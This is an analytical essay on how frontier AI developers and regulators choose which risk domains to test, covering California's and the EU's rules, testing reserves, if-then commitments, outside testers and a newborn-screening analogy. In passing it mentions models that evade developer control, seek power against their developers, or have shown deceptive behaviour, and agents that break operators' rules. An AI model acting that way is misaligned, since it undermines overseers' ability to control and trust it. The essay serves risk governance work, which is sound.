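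OpenAI wrote the same document to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026. The Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The dollar threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is hundreds of times higher.

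But the incident must also take one of a few forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers manipulation only when it amounts to theft, which includes theft by false pretences. It would therefore cover a model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion in one incident without human supervision, but not fraudsters who directed the same model to do so. It would not cover an influence operation, however many votes it changed.

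A legislature that lowers the severity threshold can thus still leave a domain out by listing which routes to harm count. California's lawmakers chose routes that experts had already analysed, which makes the law easier to enforce but gives developers no reason to study manipulation. Since both California's definition and the Preparedness Framework leave manipulation out, it almost certainly appears in OpenAI's document because of the EU Code.

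### What the European Commission has asked for

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety work matched the Code. The Commission can now demand documents, run its own tests of a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have a longer transition period.

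Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports the Commission's view that providers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation, along with the Code's other specified risks and threats to fundamental rights. The Commission did not limit this requirement to the Code's signatories. Meta may therefore have to explain what it does about manipulation, although its framework does not cover the subject.

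Other rules that took effect the same day require chatbots to identify themselves as automated and deepfakes to be labeled. The Commission hopes these rules will reduce deception and manipulation. They should help against impersonation, but probably much less against persuasion, which also works on people who know they are talking to an AI.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates them to 24 August, as does Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The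 other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

The accounts differ about which companies received which questions. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's more detailed account fits with Mätzler's report that only providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission had not named the recipients or found that any company had broken the rules.

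No published account of the requests mentions manipulation. The questions about external evaluations and monitoring could still reveal that a company relies on monitoring alone, because the company would have to show what it monitors and who has checked the model. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

The AI Office has indirectly taken a position on OpenAI's preference for monitoring. It met with signatories on 17 July and discussed how data on the real-world use of models could support the assessment of systemic risk. Such data could complement evaluations before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, which falls short of replacing them. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the AI Office will accept marginal-risk clauses only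 in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Under such a clause, a developer accepts a danger because rival models already pose it. Companies could easily be tempted to make that argument about persuasion, since a small open model can be trained to persuade about as well as a large commercial one.

Checking the companies' answers takes expertise that regulators often lack. The leaders of the drafting recommended that the AI Office expand its safety unit to 100 staff. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission has asked outside experts for advice on embedded evaluations. It is also hiring contractors through *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, a call for bids with a separate lot for harmful manipulation. The contractors for that lot are to run workshops that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and to build tests that the Commission keeps private so that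 developers can't train their models to pass them.

According to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, the manipulation lot is worth €1.2 million out of about €9 million, compared with €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million each for CBRN and loss of control. That is a modest sum, since one good study of manipulation can need ten thousand participants. But the Commission can order a company to restrict a model, so it could act on a bad result from the start. The Commission may also have a threshold for manipulation before some of the companies it supervises do.

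## Voluntary ways to break the loop

Developers can set aside money for a neglected domain or write a response in advance without a regulator requiring it. Governments and researchers can run tests that no developer has chosen to run. Each remedy breaks the loop at a different point and has its own typical way of failing.

### A reserved share of the testing budget

A developer can reserve part of its testing effort for domains without a planned response and forbid the release team from using it for anything else. The lack of a plan then no longer leads to a lack of testing, because testers can examine a domain without first showing that the results would change a decision. Economists call this exploration, as when a seller occasionally charges an unusual price to learn about demand.

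Suppose a developer has 100 units of testing effort for each release and ten domains with no planned response. A screening test takes 1 unit per domain. A deeper test, which makes no mistakes, takes 5, and the developer runs it only where the screen is positive. As in the earlier example, each domain has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the screen catches 70% of dangerous cases and flags 10% of safe ones.

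The ten screens take 10 units of effort. On average they flag 1.6 domains, so the deeper tests take another 8. That leaves 82 units for biology, cyberattack and the other planned domains. If one unit of effort equals one unit of loss and the developer can design a response after a positive result, the options compare as follows.

| Approach to the ten domains | Testing effort | Expected harm and cost of responses | Total |
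|---|---|---|---|
| Test none | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Screen all ten, then run deeper tests where a screen is positive | 18 | 68.5 | 86.5 |
| Run the deeper test on all ten | 50 | 55 | 105 |

The number of positive screens will vary, but a reserve of 25 units covers the screens and three deeper tests, which is enough about 94% of the time.

The 18 units are well spent unless they would have prevented more than 31.5 units of loss in the planned domains. The model by Bova and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that they would. In it, the chance that a set of tests misses the crossing of a danger threshold is

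exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where *r* is the sensitivity of the tests at each level of danger between the threshold and the model's true level. With no tests, *r* is zero and the developer is certain to miss the crossing. Suppose each unit of effort adds 0.5 to the total under the integral. The first unit in an untested domain cuts the chance of a miss from 100% to 61%, while the tenth unit in a well-tested one cuts it from 1.1% to 0.7%. The 0.5 is invented, but the returns diminish at any constant rate.

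The example depends heavily on the price of the deeper test, and above about 13 units the scheme costs more than it saves. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a really convincing version of the novice experiment on biological weapons, in which each participant might get $50,000 and perhaps three months in a laboratory to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. With 100 participants, that is $5 million before any prizes. A reserve the size of the one in this example could not pay for such a study in several domains, so its deeper tests would have to be more modest.

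Screens also become less useful as models improve, because an easy test is reassuring only while models fail it. The UK's institute found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% in two years. If every domain screened positive, the developer would need 60 units instead of 18.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes a cheaper way to keep up with new models by forecasting their *uplift*, which is how well people do a harmful task with a model divided by how well they do it without one. Researchers would use human trials on older models to work out how uplift depends on ordinary benchmark scores, then forecast each new model's uplift from its scores. They would run new trials only as spot checks or when a forecast exceeds a set level. But a neglected domain has no old trials to base a forecast on, so the reserve would first have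 to pay for a few.

There is little direct evidence that reserves work in AI. None of the frameworks described so far sets aside a fixed share, and OpenAI's Research Categories, the nearest equivalent, do not commit the company to a test at each release. A manager who controls both budgets might borrow from the reserve whenever a biology result looks worrying, so someone outside the release team would have to control the money.

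### Responses written before the evidence

An if-then commitment is a promise to put certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay if the safeguards are not ready. It cuts the link between missing evidence and missing plans, since the developer writes the plan first. Karnofsky gives five conditions for a good trigger, which he calls a tripwire:

- It is connected to a plausible account of how the capability would cause harm.
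- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
- Without those safeguards, there is a real chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

A domain with no known safeguard can still meet these conditions. The condition about difficult safeguards favours such domains, because a developer should apply a quick, inexpensive fix as soon as the danger seems plausible. One of Karnofsky's examples of a suitable safeguard is assurance that a model is not seeking power against its developers' wishes, and he writes that nobody knows how or when that will be reliably possible.

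They also don't require test results. Karnofsky judges what might emerge soon mostly by imagining a model with the skills of a particular human expert, copied many times and offered to many users.

His conditions do exclude some dangers. For example, he expects banks to respond to early AI fraud by spending more on detection, which might keep the total damage down. In his earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he wrote that commitments suit domains where prevention is feasible, and that noticing and reacting may work better for risks that build up through many small incidents. But slow harms are easy to miss, so a developer that leaves such a domain out of its commitments has a greater need for regular tests there.

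Karnofsky still included persuasion three months after the primer. His trigger is a model that dramatically increases the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured for instance in votes changed per dollar. To test for it, persuasion experts would design the best possible campaign around the model, and researchers would compare it with conventional methods on randomly assigned volunteers. The first response would be to review more closely how the model persuades people and whom that favours.

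A written threshold would have given developers something to compare later studies with. According to the May 2025 cost estimate, a chatbot campaign would get between 1.4 and 2.1 times as many votes as a conventional one for the same money. A developer whose framework set the threshold at three times could have recorded that the model was below it and checked again with the next model.

The best evidence that such commitments change behaviour comes from Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) reports that its first policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it switched these filters on in May 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who had joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy, believes that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like that policy. The filters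 needed work from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is defending his own project, but he also says he is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it received.

The commitments helped much less in determining whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

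The more serious problem is that when a domain has no known safeguard, the only response available at first is delay, which is also the most burdensome. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that models have already shown the kind of deceptive behaviour that would have triggered a pause under any commitment written in 2020, and that companies should therefore pause while they work out what safeguards are appropriate.

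Karnofsky describes how such a demanding response affected testing inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop development unilaterally. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, lists this perverse incentive among the company's reasons for revising the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the implied promise to pause unilaterally with published goals and regular risk reports.

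A critic can read the same history as proof that voluntary commitments last only until they become hard to keep. In Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. Both accounts can be true. A commitment too weak to delay anything changes little, but one that would halt a company while its rivals carry on gives its staff a reason to doubt every alarming result. Karnofsky now favours targets that are ambitious but achievable. For a neglected domain, that suggests a modest response the company would actually carry out.

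### Cheap first responses

A modest planned response can be closer monitoring, a smaller release or a second test. Planning any of these breaks the loop in which missing plans lead to missing tests, because a test result can now change what happens next.

If the only available response removes 30% of the harm in the earlier example (a 10% chance of danger and a harm of 100), a perfect test costing 1 is worth running when the response costs between about 1.1 and 20. Above 20, the response's net benefit is too small to justify the test. Below 1.1, it is better to skip the test and apply the response to every model. The most useful first responses therefore cost little enough that a developer would readily accept them, but too much to apply everywhere.

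Monitoring qualifies if developers assign investigators to a particular danger or make customers prove who they are. Releasing a model to a few thousand users for a month before everyone else gets it also qualifies. Basic abuse monitoring, which developers run on all their models anyway, does not.

Publishing the result takes even less effort. When Anthropic switched on its weapons filters, it wrote a report explaining why it thought they were adequate. Karnofsky says that staff who later proposed changes to the filters were often reminded that the company would have to explain those changes in the next update. A developer that doesn't know how to counter manipulation could still promise to publish its manipulation test score with each release and explain any large rise.

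Some responses also work for dangers nobody has named. Karnofsky notes in his Carnegie primer that many threats call for the same safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. In October 2026 American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for when AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before work resumes and notifying the government. A company can rehearse these steps without knowing what the agent will do. They would not help much with a chatbot that changes someone's mind without breaking a rule.

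Low-effort responses, such as monitoring, fail when they become permanent. Once a domain has a monitoring team, a manager can report that the company is dealing with it, and an alarm that should have led to a better safeguard leads only to more monitoring. A developer can guard against this by writing down now what it will do if the first response has not solved the problem by a certain date.

### Testers with a mandate of their own

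A government institute or a university can test for a danger that no developer plans to do anything about, so evidence can exist even when developers run no tests. The persuasion studies show that this works, but also that outside evidence does not oblige a developer to write a plan.

Outside testers have constraints too. When the UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would handle through other programmes. He listed its concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child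 sexual abuse. He also set up a team on criminal misuse and kept the risk of models escaping human control in the institute's remit.

The government denied that this was a change, telling the UK Parliament that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, though it may be a fair account of how the staff spent most of their time.

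Kyle's letter does not mention manipulation of public opinion, which the institute had explicitly addressed before (Fortune, 2025). The work continued anyway, and the institute's researchers helped to run the 2026 comparison of AI with champion debaters. A remit that lists examples leaves staff some room to work on other topics, but bias was explicitly excluded.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate its national-security evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This narrower remit resembles the loop, because a danger is hard to demonstrate before anyone has tested for it. The department also asked the center to assess foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, which covers part of manipulation risk but not manipulation by American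 models.

The centre, since renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has problems beyond its remit. *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, El Comercio's Spanish version of an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor left after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the same report, the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften or bury results. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre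 more money and attention.

The centre still produces some work. It helped write the incident practices and worked with Scale AI on a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the roughly 30 models tested usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for the answer. The benchmark is useful, but most large developers already have thresholds for chemistry.

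Proposals to give American testers more power have the same gap. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The White House completed the testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A bill introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says they would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The bill would make the government much better at testing for dangers that developers already test for.

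Universities are freer to choose their subjects, but slower, and they often work with models that the public can already use. They also depend on funders, who may ask for evidence that a danger is serious before paying for a study of it. Ideally a neglected domain would have several outside testers who answer to different people, so that no single minister or funder could end the work.

### Newborn screening

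Medicine has a strict version of the rule that a test should have a planned response. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), written for the World Health Organization by Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner, lists ten principles for deciding when to test apparently healthy people. One is that there should be an accepted treatment for patients found to have the disease. Without a treatment, a screening programme would do little for families except give them bad news earlier.

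The rule can also keep a disease from being screened for. Some treatments work best before symptoms appear, but without screening, doctors can find babies at that stage only if an older sibling's illness has warned them. That leaves few such babies to treat, so researchers struggle to show that early treatment works.

Wilson and Jungner distinguished screening, which aims to bring patients to treatment, from surveys, which aim to learn how common a disease is and how it develops. This distinction allows a research pilot to go ahead where a routine programme cannot, provided the parents know what they are agreeing to.

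Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Without treatment or help with breathing, most babies with the severe form die before age two. In January 2016, when no approved drug existed, researchers began offering a genetic test for it at three hospitals in New York City. Kraszewski, Kay and colleagues report in *Pilot study of population-based newborn screening for spinal muscular atrophy in New York state* (2018) that 93% of parents accepted. In a year they tested 3,826 babies and found one who was likely to develop the severe form. She entered a trial of the drug nusinersen at 15 days old, and at 12 months she was meeting all her developmental milestones.

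American regulators approved nusinersen in December 2016, while the pilot was still running, and in July 2018 the federal government added the disease to its recommended screening list for newborns. The drug's trials probably influenced both decisions more than the one case the pilot found. The disease affects roughly one baby in 10,000, so a pilot of this size would have found no cases about two-thirds of the time. The pilot mainly showed that hospitals could run the test and that parents would accept it.

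The researchers had a possible response when they ran this test, because they could refer the baby to a drug trial. An AI developer could do the equivalent by testing for manipulation while trying out an experimental safeguard and measuring whether the safeguard makes the model less manipulative.

New York's experience with Krabbe disease, another inherited disorder of the nervous system, shows the risk of moving to routine screening when the treatment is poor. The state began screening in 2006, and Orsini, Kay and colleagues (2016) reported on the first eight years. Among nearly two million babies, the programme identified five with the severe early form. Four received a stem-cell transplant. Two died of complications, and the other two had moderate to severe developmental delays. The fifth child died untreated. Doctors were also monitoring dozens of healthy children who might fall ill later,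 which left their parents with lasting uncertainty.

Exploratory tests are easier to justify in AI than in medicine, because a false alarm does not harm the model. But a developer's response to a false alarm can harm people, for example if a crude filter against manipulation stops a chatbot from discussing suicide or politics.

### Which domains get a share, and when to stop

Any worried person could name an untested domain and ask for a share of the reserve. If fifty domains qualified on the terms of the worked example, screening and follow-up would take 90 of the developer's 100 units.

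With the same screen and costs, a domain is worth screening only if its chance of being dangerous is above about 5%, which excludes many of them. Someone who proposes a domain should therefore have to describe a causal path to serious harm, a screen that could detect the capability, and at least one possible response to a positive result, even if that is only a better test. A fixed ceiling on the reserve limits how many of the remaining domains are screened at each release. A developer with fifty qualifying domains and a reserve for ten could rotate them, screening each at every fifth release.

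The number of known problems is a poor guide to which domain should go first. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that they found few open problems in some stages of risk management because those stages are too little explored for anyone to say what the problems are, not because they are better developed or less important. The warning applies equally well to risk domains.

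A clean screen is the simplest reason to stop testing a domain. In the example, it lowers the estimate from 10% to 3.6%, below the 5% line, but the estimate rises again as models improve. If each new model has a 2% chance of gaining the capability, the developer should screen the next model and then every second one for as long as the results stay clean. The developer therefore tests less often but doesn't stop entirely. If it judged that new models had almost no chance of gaining the capability, it could stop for years.

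Other reasons to stop do not depend on the score:

- Analysis shows that even a model that passed every test could not do serious harm in the domain.
- The developer has looked for responses, including delay, and can explain why none would reduce the harm by more than it costs.
- The developer already applies its safeguard to every model and would not remove it whatever the test found.
- The screen no longer separates models, because all of them pass. In this case the developer should replace the screen or move to a deeper test, since the domain may have become more dangerous.

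Having no planned response is not an acceptable reason to stop testing a domain, and neither is a lack of known incidents if people would be unlikely to notice the harm. A developer that stops should record why and what would make it start again, so that whoever inherits the decision knows whether the domain was tested and set aside or never examined.
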